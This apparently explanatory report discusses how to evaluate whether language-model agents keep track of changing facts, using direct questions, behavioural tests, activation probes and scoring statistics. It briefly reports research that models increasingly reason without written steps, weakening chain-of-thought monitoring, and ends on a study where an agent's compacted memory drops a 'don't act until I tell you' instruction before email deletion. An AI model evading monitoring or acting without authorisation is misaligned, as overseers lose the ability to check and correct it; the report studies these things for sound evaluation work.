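A stricter test would repeat the observation the agent had just received, word for word. This adds no information, so an improvement could only come from the agent taking in what it already had. Another control would add an equally long description of facts irrelevant to the next step. If that also helped, the correction itself would explain less of the improvement.

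### Estimate, verify and update

Wang and colleagues also developed a fix in which the agent writes down its beliefs before each action. It states what it expected the last action to do (estimate), compares this with what happened (verify), and rewrites a short description of where it is, what it is holding and what it knows about the relevant objects (update). This description replaces most of the history in the model's input.

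They tested the routine in ALFWorld and two other simulators, VirtualHome (household activities) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The table gives success rates on tasks in scenarios not used in training.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on demonstrations | 20.1% → 33.6% | 8.0% → 25.6% | 11.2% → 24.8% |
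| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on demonstrations | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The gains for DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that received the routine only as an instruction, are small and could be due to chance. The test sets contain 134, 125 and 161 tasks, so the improvements in the first row amount to about three, one and five tasks. DeepSeek gained more, up to 8 points, when it otherwise acted without writing any reasoning, which suggests that ordinary reasoning already provides part of the routine's benefit. Across all the tests, the average gain was about 3 points for DeepSeek and about 10 for the two small Qwen models.

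The larger gains are hard to dismiss, but the small models also learned to write the routine during training. The comparison therefore changes both what they learned and what they write at each step, so it doesn't show that the same instruction would help a model of that size without that training.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the routine helps simply because the agent writes more or reads less. When DeepSeek reflected several times before acting in ALFWorld, it used more reasoning text than with the routine (153 tokens against 138) but succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%, a difference of about five tasks). In ScienceWorld, a method that only summarises the history reached 64.9% on the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 70.8% for the routine. So a shorter history probably accounts for some of the improvement, but not all of it.

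Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to surprise, since an agent that has committed to a prediction should notice when the prediction fails. But by their own formulas, the model already has the new observation in its input when it writes the estimate, so the estimate isn't a real prediction. The agent's answers to their questions at each stage of the routine fit this reading. The belief score had already moved towards the truth after the estimate, which a prediction made without the observation would have no reason to cause. The score became positive after the comparison and rose most when the agent rewrote its description. The benefit may come mainly from making the agent state what it has just seen. Having the agent write its estimate before the observation arrives would test this properly.

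## Checking the answers against other signs of belief

An agent can correctly answer a question about the current state and still work from outdated information. Chao and colleagues describe an assistant whose user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the assistant correctly mentioned the move. But when a request for neighbourhood resources was worded as if the user still lived in Seattle, the assistant's memory search ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best entry about Austin tenth. An evaluator who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the assistant was up to date.

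Evidence that doesn't depend on asking can come from what the agent does, what it writes while reasoning, and the activity inside the model.

### Behaviour

An action reveals a belief only if a different belief would have led to a different action. Suppose an agent saved a settings file in one folder and later read a message that a colleague had moved it to another. If the evaluator asks for a change to the file, an agent that took in the message will open the new folder first, and one that still believes the file is in the old folder will open that one. Only the first folder opened counts as evidence of the agent's earlier belief, because an agent that doesn't find the file in the old folder has new evidence about where it is.

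*Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) describes robots making the same kind of mistake. Robots whose memory stored only where they had last seen things looked for a car in its old parking place and for a cup on an empty pantry rack. Looking first in the old place isn't always an error, because it may still be the most likely location if nothing has suggested that the object moved. The evaluator therefore has to make sure that the agent receives information about the change before the test.

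In the database example, if the agent deletes the old database after the colleague has started writing to it again, it may well not know about the colleague. But if it holds back, that doesn't show that it knows, because it could be waiting for sign-off or for the backup, or it might always hesitate before deleting anything.

A better test offers two equally cautious actions. In this version, the colleague never pauses. At step 90 the agent reads that the colleague is editing the orders table, and at step 95 it receives a message that the colleague has finished and moved on to the customer table. The agent copies both tables at step 100. Just before the deadline, the evaluator tells the agent that there is time to copy one of them again. Only the customer table has changed since step 100, so an agent that took in the second message will choose that table, while one that still relies on what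 it read at step 90 will choose the orders table.

An agent that remembers neither message may pick the customer table because it comes first in a list. To detect this, the evaluator can reverse the colleague's move in half the runs. Over 40 runs, an agent that keeps track will be right nearly every time, one that always picks the customer table will be right in 20, and one that relies on the first message will nearly always be wrong. An agent could also pick whichever table its text mentioned last, so some runs should include a later, irrelevant line about the other table, such as its size. If the agent looks at the audit log before choosing, the evaluator should record that separately, since it may do so out of doubt or just habit.

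Such a test covers only one fact and takes effort to build, so it suits the few facts that matter most. The evaluator can run it in a side branch with a copy of the simulator.

With many runs, a statistical comparison can replace some of this design work. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate context, they gave the same case and asked for a decision. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about the diagnosis, the decision should not help to predict who is ill among patients with the same reported probability. In symbols:

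a ⊥ θ | p

Here a is the action, θ is the true state and p is the reported probability. The formula means that, once p is known, a carries no further information about θ.

Suppose the database agent reports a 16% chance that the colleague is writing in each of 100 runs, and the colleague is writing in 16 of them. In separate branches, the agent waits in 40 runs and goes ahead in 60. If the colleague is writing in 13 of the 40 runs where the agent waits (33%) but only 3 of the 60 where it goes ahead (5%), the agent's choices contain information that its answers leave out.

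This test requires no assumption about how much the agent minds waiting or losing data. But an agent that reports and acts at random also passes it, so Yamin and colleagues also check that choices shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They count any link between action and truth as part of the agent's belief, so an agent that waits whenever it sees the word "warning" would seem to know something about the colleague if warnings happen to appear when the colleague is writing.

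They found that the models' reports left out information that their decisions revealed, but only a little for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports this with a different method, which infers a model's belief from many of its responses. For the best models, a single reported probability accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of that inferred belief. Weak models' reports were much less informative. Asking models what they believe is therefore a better measure than critics might expect, at least for capable models. However, the medical cases gave the model the evidence when it made its decision, whereas the database agent may have read the crucial message 200 steps earlier.

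### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes mentions the state unprompted. The evaluator marks every passage that states or clearly implies a value for one of the facts behind the questions, and notes how sure the agent seems. The method in *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which trains a model to describe the state in single claims and label each one on a scale from certain to unknown, could serve as a template.

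The table shows invented passages from a run in which the colleague starts writing again at step 180.

| Step | Passage | Belief about the colleague | Certainty | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | "The colleague has paused, so these counts will hold." | Not writing | Certain | Not writing |
| 187 | "Next I'll copy the invoices." | None stated | None stated | Writing |
| 240 | "The old database should be idle by now." | Not writing | Likely | Writing |

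The coder, whether a person or another model, should not see the last column. A second coder should mark a sample independently, to show how much the coding depends on judgement. The passage at step 187 counts as missing data, because an agent may know what the colleague is doing and have no reason to mention it. Treating silence as ignorance would penalise agents that write little.

The text can also lag behind the decision it seems to explain. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal on a small grid. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction immediately. For 753 decisions, they could identify where the text committed to a direction. In all but one, the model's forced choices had settled on the final direction before that point, with a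 median lead of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's forced choice followed the transplanted reasoning. A written statement about the state can influence what the agent does next, but where the statement appears in the text is a poor guide to when the agent formed the belief.

Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic training makes them better at predicting text. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's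 tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Working out that a copied table is out of date takes far less thought, so a capable agent could do it without writing anything down.

### Internal activity

For every token it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, one list at each of its layers. If the model represents whether the colleague is writing, the activations should differ systematically between runs in which the colleague is writing and runs in which nobody is. Researchers look for such differences with a simple classifier, usually called a linear probe, which is unrelated to the freeze probe. For the database agent, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

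1. Run the simulated move several hundred times, with the colleague writing at the pause in about half the runs.
2. At each pause, save the activations from one layer at the last token before the agent responds, and take the true answer from the simulator.
3. Using 80% of the runs, fit the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) so that p is close to 1 when the colleague is writing and close to 0 otherwise.
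4. Apply the fitted formula to the other runs and count how often it is right.

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The formula is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer on its own from raw information in the activations.

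The runs in step 4 should differ from the training runs in wording, timing and table names. Otherwise the classifier may have learned to recognise a phrase that happened to accompany the right answer. As a further control, the evaluator shuffles the labels across the runs and retrains the classifier. Its accuracy on new runs should then fall to chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a related control in which each word gets a random but fixed label. A classifier that learns those labels can memorise words, so its success on the real labels is less impressive.

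These controls help to establish that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the evaluator has to alter the activations, for example by shifting them in the direction of w so that they indicate the colleague is writing. If the agent then postpones the deletion, but doesn't postpone it after an equally large shift in a random direction, that is good evidence that the model uses the information.

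A classifier trained on the ground truth learns to find whatever predicts the truth, which may not be what the agent believes. Yamin and colleagues similarly note that labels bring in outside information. If a log line in the agent's text shows the colleague's new connection, the classifier may detect that line even though the agent never drew the conclusion. Runs in which the agent answers or acts wrongly are therefore the most informative. If the classifier still gives the true answer in those runs, it is probably detecting the evidence rather than the agent's belief.

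#### From board games to language models

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) found that a linear classifier could read the current properties of objects in a text from the activations of two language models, BART and T5. Editing the activations changed what the models wrote next, so the models were using the information. In 2023, other researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello and recovered the position of the pieces from its activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains how they tested whether the model used this information. They altered the internal board, and the predicted moves changed to match. Shai and colleagues (2024) extended the method from facts to probabilities. They found that small models trained on the output of a process with hidden states encode the belief an ideal observer would hold about those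 states. This showed that the information was present, but not that the models used it.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested for both in six general-purpose language models. They gave each model strings of 20,000 letters generated by processes with hidden states, and calculated the belief that the evidence supported after each letter. A linear formula recovered this belief from the model's activations with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit collapsed when the beliefs were shuffled. When they replaced the activations at the last ten letters with those for a different belief, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

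Language models can therefore represent something close to the result of the update rule, and use it. But each belief also implies probabilities for the next letter, and Balcells and colleagues could not rule out that the edits worked only through those probabilities. They also found that, for three of the four kinds of process, a linear formula could recover the supposed belief surprisingly well even when the letters had no hidden structure. This is probably because the calculated belief depends heavily on the last few letters, which the activations store anyway. So a high score for presence can come from stored observations that the model has never combined.

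#### Boxes and grids

Another experiment suggests that models may not keep a running picture of the state at all. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects in seven boxes, with instructions to add, remove or move them. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, classifiers identified whether an object was in the box named in that sentence with close to 90% accuracy, against about 50% by chance. Classifiers that had to locate objects in any of the boxes were less than 30% accurate, against about 12% by chance.

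Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collected the relevant facts only once the text made clear which box it was about. If agents work in the same way, asking the question in a side branch may itself lead the agent to produce a correct answer. The evidence doesn't settle whether agents do work this way, because these models completed a sentence without any written reasoning, and a linear classifier at one position can miss information held elsewhere or in another form.

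The same study found evidence that the models relied on a mark they gave to removed objects. The mark steered them away from naming the object, even when the sentence was about a different box. This led to predictable mistakes, and cancelling the mark corrected some of them. An agent that worked the same way might delete a file in one folder and then overlook a file with the same name in another.

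*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations and actions of an agent, also gpt-oss-20b, that had to find its way across grids with walls. A small neural network decoded the contents of each cell from the activations with about 70% accuracy, while a linear classifier reached only 39% on one grid size. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid.

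Comparing the agent's moves with the decoded map helps separate a false belief from a bad choice, but the classifier's errors can also make a wrong move look sensible. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the agent's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the map were a faithful copy of what guided the agent, the agent's moves should have fitted it at least as well as they fitted the real grid. Editing the activations in a single layer did not change the agent's moves, but editing all layers at once did. The experiment therefore did not show that the agent used the particular information the classifier had read.

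Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap with the same model. Before the agent reasoned, classifiers correctly identified in 100% of held-out cases whether it had the key and whether the door was open. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door. Accuracy for exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. An evaluator who ran the classifiers only just before the action would have underestimated how much information was available earlier. Editing the activations gave the researchers only limited control over the agent's moves, whereas transplanting text redirected the moves.

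Both agents could see the whole grid at every step. Arghal and colleagues chose this setup partly because even leading models did poorly when they could see only part of the grid. These experiments therefore show what a model represents about text it can see, but they do not test whether it keeps track of a change that has gone out of view.

### When the signs agree or disagree

Suppose an evaluator tests whether the agent knows that the customer table needs copying again, and takes a classifier reading before the question appears in the text. The table below gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results.

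| Answer | Choice of table | Classifier reading | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The agent knew the fact and used it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The classifier missed the information |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The agent had the information but did not act on it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The question prompted the agent to work out the fact |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The question or answer format was at fault |
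| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The choice had another cause, such as habit or luck |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The evidence was in the text, but the agent drew no conclusion |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The agent had a false belief or never received the information |

The agent's written reasoning can help decide between these explanations. If the agent wrote at step 150 that the customer copy was out of date, the question at step 200 did not produce that idea. Outside evaluators of a closed commercial model usually cannot see its activations and may see only a summary of its reasoning, so they have to rely mainly on its answers and behaviour.

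Agreement between signs is more convincing when each could have failed separately. One prominent log line can lead to a right answer, a right choice and a right classifier reading, and all three may go wrong together once that line drops out of the text. Disagreement in a single run is also weak evidence. A classifier that is right 90% of the time will disagree with the other signs in about 10 of every 100 runs, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

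## Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the percentage of questions an agent answers correctly, but an agent that never updates its beliefs can score well. Most facts stay the same between one pause and the next, so the last known value is usually right.

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents on the database move, using the same 10 recorded runs for both. Each run has 4 pauses, and each agent answers 5 yes/no questions at every pause, giving 200 answers per agent. Three questions concern perception (whether anyone is writing to the old database, whether the backup has finished, and whether 100 GB of disk space is free). One concerns comprehension (whether every copied table is up to date), and one concerns projection (whether the remaining tables will fit). In 20 of the 200 cases, two per run, the right answer has changed since the agent last saw it.

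Agent A always gives the last value it saw. Agent B tries to work out what has changed since then, for example by accounting for the disk space its own copying has used.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 180 unchanged facts | 180 | 170 |
| Right on the 20 changed facts | 0 | 12 |
| Right in total | 180 (90%) | 182 (91%) |

The totals differ by one percentage point, although agent A missed every change and agent B caught more than half of them.

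### Hits, false alarms and balanced accuracy

The hit rate is the share of real changes that an agent reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged facts that it wrongly reports as changed. Agent B's hit rate is 12/20, or 60%, and its false-alarm rate is 10/180, or 5.6%. Both rates are zero for agent A. An evaluator needs the two together, because an agent that reported a change every time would have a perfect hit rate. (The Atlanta controllers' scores for separation problems had this weakness.)

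McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, describes a military exercise in which a high hit rate misleadingly made one team look better informed than the others. Players in five countries judged whether statements about a fictional crisis were true, and every national team got about 71% right. The team with the high hit rate was more willing to answer "true". It accepted 81% of the true statements, while the others averaged 68%, but it also accepted 45% of the false ones, the highest rate of any team.

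Balanced accuracy is the average of an agent's accuracy on changed facts and its accuracy on unchanged facts. For agent A it is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin. For agent B it is (60% + 94.4%) / 2 = 77.2%.

Balanced accuracy can still hide whether an agent's mistakes are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two models on a test of when to call a tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. It is therefore best to report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside balanced accuracy.

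### Sensitivity and caution

Signal detection theory separates an agent's ability to tell changed facts from unchanged ones from its readiness to report a change. It assumes that the agent has some amount of evidence for a change in each case and reports one when that amount passes a threshold. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the average evidence for changed facts and the average for unchanged facts, in standard deviations:

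d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. For agent B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.056) is −1.59, so d′ is about 1.85. An agent that only guessed would have a d′ of 0.

The threshold is calculated as c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)), which gives 0.67 for agent B. A positive value means that the agent is biased against reporting changes. With the same d′ but a neutral threshold (c = 0), agent B would catch about 82% of changes and raise false alarms on about 18% of unchanged facts. Its balanced accuracy would rise to 82%, but its raw accuracy would fall from 91% to 82%, so an evaluator who chose by raw accuracy would reject the version that catches more changes. Separating the threshold from sensitivity is also useful in practice, because Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold in four models without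 significantly changing their sensitivity.

The index works badly for agent A, because z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) handles such cases with a common correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. This would give agent A a d′ of 0.79, although the agent cannot detect any change. The score is above zero only because there are nine times as many unchanged facts as changed ones.

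Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, prefer an alternative called A′, which is more robust in small samples. For agent A, however, the formula for A′ divides zero by zero. The formula for d′ also assumes the evidence has the same spread for changed and unchanged facts, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it tested. With only 20 changes, balanced accuracy is safer as the main figure, and d′ is a useful supplement.

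### Scoring stated probabilities

If the agents state probabilities, the evaluator can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false), averaged over all answers. Lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.36 at 60% confidence, 0.81 at 90%, and 0.98 at 99%.

Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% adds little to the penalty, even though 99% is a much stronger claim. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also gives the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth. Under this score, the penalties for the same three errors are 0.92, 2.30 and 4.61, and there is no upper limit. The score suits facts where a confident mistake could lead to an irreversible action, but one wrong answer given with complete certainty makes the average infinite.

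An agent is well calibrated if the statements to which it gives 90% confidence are true about 90% of the time. Suppose agent B gives 90% confidence whenever it reports a change and 95% whenever it reports none. Of the 22 changes it reports, only 12 (55%) are real, so it is badly overconfident when it reports a change. It is well calibrated when it reports no change, since 96% of those 178 reports are right.

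An overall measure of calibration would barely reflect Agent B's 35-point gap between confidence and accuracy on reported changes. Across all its answers, Agent B's average confidence is 94% and its accuracy is 91%, a gap of 3 points. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is about 4%, near the low end of the 2.6% to 26.6% range that *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* found across its systems.

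Agent B's Brier score is 0.079, and it would improve to about 0.066 if the agent claimed 55% confidence in the changes it reports. Agent A scores 0.100 if it is certain every time. When only a tenth of the facts have changed, an agent that tracked nothing could give each fact a 10% chance of having changed and score 0.090. Agent B does slightly better than this baseline, and agent A does worse. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a looser threshold, treating scores above 0.25 as clear overconfidence. An agent would score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

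#### The truth or the evidence

The Brier score can compare the agent's stated probability with either the hidden truth or the belief the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5, the agent says 0.9, and the fact is true. The squared error against the truth is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which looks excellent. The squared error against the evidence-supported belief is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, which shows that the agent was overconfident and lucky. If the fact had been false, the error against the truth would have been 0.81.

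Over many such cases the average error against the truth is 0.41, which is the sum of two parts:

expected Brier score = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

Here b is the probability the evidence supports and q is the probability the agent stated. The first part, 0.25 in this case, is uncertainty that no agent with the same evidence could avoid. The second part, 0.16, is the agent's own error. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that if two sets of answers rest on the same evidence, the unavoidable part cancels when the evaluator subtracts one Brier score from the other. With enough cases, an evaluator can therefore tell which of two agents is closer to the evidence-supported belief even when that belief is unknown, as it is in a live system.

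In small samples, luck can still largely determine a score based on the truth. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of an object under one of four cups. After the agent lifts two cups and finds nothing, the object could be under either of the others. A judge who knows the answer gives half marks to an agent that names both remaining cups, and full marks or none to one that picks a single cup, depending on whether the pick is right. When the researchers scored beliefs against the evidence, picking a single cup always got the worst score, even if the pick was right.

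An evaluator can detect a model's failure to look for useful evidence by comparing the model with two ideal reasoners. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this with one reasoner that receives the model's evidence and another that gathers its own. A gap between the model and the first reasoner means the model updated incorrectly. If the second reasoner does better than the first, the model lost accuracy because of what it chose to check.

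### Why 200 answers are worth about 42

Answers from the same run tend to be right or wrong together. An agent that misses the colleague's return at one pause will probably still be wrong at the next, and may also wrongly think the customer table is up to date. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, compared the state implied by agents' histories with the real state and found that errors were correlated over time.

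The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in a sample. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per run and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same run. In the example, m is 20 and ρ is 0.2, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 answers therefore carry as much information as 200 / 4.8, or about 42, independent answers. The margin of error on agent B's accuracy grows from about 4 points to about 9.

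Asking more questions in each run would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.2, the answers from one run can never be worth more than 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent ones, so ten runs can't provide more than 50. Ten extra runs, however, would raise the total from 42 to 83. Zhang and Martinez (2025) found a more extreme case in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, where models judged the same item ten times and, on one set of items, the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

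The evaluator should estimate the correlation between answers in the same group from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which increases when answers from the same group deviate from the average in the same direction. On a reading test with several questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. Such corrections are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. Ten runs are enough for a pilot study but not for a precise comparison.

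Runs can also be less independent than they look. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), three runs with the model's randomness turned off produced identical responses, so together they gave no more information than one run.

Miller recommends comparing two agents by taking the difference between their scores on each question. Agent B beats agent A on 12 questions and loses on 10, so its lead in raw accuracy could easily be due to chance. The comparison is fair because both agents answered from the same histories. If each had done its own run, an agent that checked often would have faced fewer changed facts, and perhaps only the hardest ones.

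### Weighting by consequence

A missed change could lead the agent to delete the colleague's new records, whereas a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary check. If the evaluator decides that a miss is 20 times as bad, and so gives 20 penalty points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, agent A gets 400 points for its 20 misses. Agent B gets 8 × 20 + 10 = 170 for its 8 misses and 10 false alarms.

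The figure of 20 is a judgement, and a different figure could reverse the ranking. Agent A comes out ahead only if a false alarm is more than 1.2 times as bad as a miss. That is implausible when an agent is about to delete something, but it could be true of an agent that halts a factory whenever it reports a change.

Questions can have different weights too. Edgar and colleagues had a senior fire officer write 42 true-or-false statements about a simulated factory fire, rate the importance of each from 0 to 10, and record what a wrong answer could lead to. A mistake about whether the roof contained asbestos, for example, could expose firefighters to it. Two other firefighters then rated the statements. The researchers dropped statements whose average rating was below 5 or whose ratings differed by at least 3 points, as well as one that was confusingly worded, which left 31.

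Evaluators should set the weights before seeing any results, as Song and Cai did, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose weights that make a particular agent win.

### Levels and time since last seen

Even a carefully weighted score can combine knowledge of unrelated facts, as a SAGAT total can. In the fire study, answers to different statements were essentially uncorrelated. The best overall score of 55.2% in Chao and colleagues' test of outdated beliefs also averages over three kinds of question. Reporting separate scores for perception, comprehension and projection avoids some of this problem.

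Accuracy also depends on how long a fact has been out of view. *TIDE* (2026) measures this for objects as the number of steps since the agent last saw the object. The same count works for any fact, and the table applies it to the 200 answers.

| Steps since last seen | Agent A, all facts | Agent B, all facts | Agent B, unchanged facts | Agent B, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 95 of 98 | 2 of 2 |
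| 11 to 50 | 54 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 51 of 54 | 5 of 6 |
| Over 50 | 28 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 24 of 28 | 5 of 12 |

Agent A remembers everything it saw, but its accuracy falls from 98% to 70% because more of the facts have changed. This decline can look like forgetting, so a plot of accuracy against time should have separate lines for changed and unchanged facts. A falling line for unchanged facts, like agent B's, suggests forgetting or false alarms.

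*LAMB* (2026) removes the effect of change by testing recall of an observation after up to eight steps that never mention its location again. With one agent's full text history, accuracy fell from 78% to 42%, where guessing would give 25%. But the answers came from a classifier that used an average over the whole text, in which each observation counts for less as the text grows. The fall therefore doesn't show that a model reading the same text would have forgotten anything.

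### A specimen result table

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals that assume a correlation of 0.2 within each run.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 200 answers from 10 runs | 90% (77–96%) | 91% (79–97%) |
| Hit rate, 20 changed facts | 0% (0–19%) | 60% (37–79%) |
| False-alarm rate, 180 unchanged facts | 0% (0–9%) | 5.6% (2–17%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77.2% |
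| d′ | Undefined | 1.85 |
| Brier score (baseline 0.090) | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| Perception: accuracy, changes caught | 93%, 0 of 8 | 97%, 7 of 8 |
| Comprehension: accuracy, changes caught | 80%, 0 of 8 | 80%, 3 of 8 |
| Projection: accuracy, changes caught | 90%, 0 of 4 | 85%, 2 of 4 |
| Cost, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm | 400 | 170 |

The hit rates are far apart, and their intervals don't overlap. The false-alarm rates show that agent B did not get its hits by reporting changes indiscriminately. Its Brier score is only slightly better than the baseline, so its stated confidence should be examined separately.

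The rows for the three levels suggest that agent B is weaker at comprehension than at perception. It caught seven of the eight changes that required only perception but three of the eight that required comprehension. It may notice that the colleague has returned but not conclude that a copied table is out of date, though eight cases are too few to be sure. For projection, agent A has the higher accuracy despite catching no changes, because most of the answers stayed the same.

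Agent B is clearly the better of the two at noticing changes, but its true hit rate could be as low as 37%. An evaluator should test it on more runs, with more changes in each, before trusting it with a job that ends in a deletion.

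## Testing long runs, memory and unannounced changes

In the scoring example, agent B missed seven of the 12 changes to facts it had not seen for more than 50 steps. A wrong answer late in a run can have four causes, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The agent may never have taken in the fact, may have lost it from memory, may still have it but fail to retrieve it, or may remember it correctly even though the fact has changed since the agent last saw it.

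Telling these apart matters more as runs get longer. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

### Four causes and how to separate them

| Cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
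|---|---|---|
| Never taken in | Ask straight after the step that should have revealed the fact | The agent is already wrong |
| Lost from memory | Ask with the agent's compacted text, then put the missing sentence back and ask again | The text lacks the fact, and restoring it corrects the answer |
| Kept but not retrieved | Ask with the text as it is, then repeat the sentence next to the question | The text contains the fact, and repeating it corrects the answer |
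| Changed unseen | Run two copies of the simulation and change the fact in only one | The agent gives the same answer in both and is wrong only where the fact changed |

Suppose an evaluator runs the database move 100 times and asks at step 290 which of the remaining steps need approval. The agent answers wrongly in 48 runs. In three of these, it had also answered wrongly at step 4, just after reading the instruction. In the other 45, the compacted summary omits the instruction in 36 runs and contains it in nine. Putting the instruction back into the summary corrects 34 of the 36 answers, and repeating it next to the question corrects eight of the nine. Compaction therefore accounts for 34 of the 48 errors, and three remain unexplained.

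The evaluator should restore one sentence rather than the whole history, because a full history makes the text much longer, which can lower accuracy by itself.

An instruction about approval doesn't change, so only the first three causes apply to it. To test whether the agent notices the colleague's return, the evaluator runs two copies of the simulation from step 100 and has the colleague return in only one. An agent that says "nobody is writing" in both has remembered correctly but missed the change. If the agent is wrong from the start, the evaluator checks the log for a tool output that reported the fact. If there is one, the agent ignored it, as in the belief inertia study.

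A test that introduces several difficulties at once can't show which one caused a failure. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models collect keys and find a door on a grid, seeing only a small window around them. What they saw was sometimes wrong, conditions shifted every 25 steps, and the game moved the player elsewhere every 50. On a 6-by-6 grid, GPT-5.2 won 48% of games and Gemini 3 Pro won 50%. On a 10-by-10 grid, they won 26% and 38%. Any of the four difficulties, or bad planning, could have caused a loss. The researchers also varied one difficulty at a time, but ran only five games per setting.

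### What compaction drops

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the kind of failure Summer Yue described. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the agent's text passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

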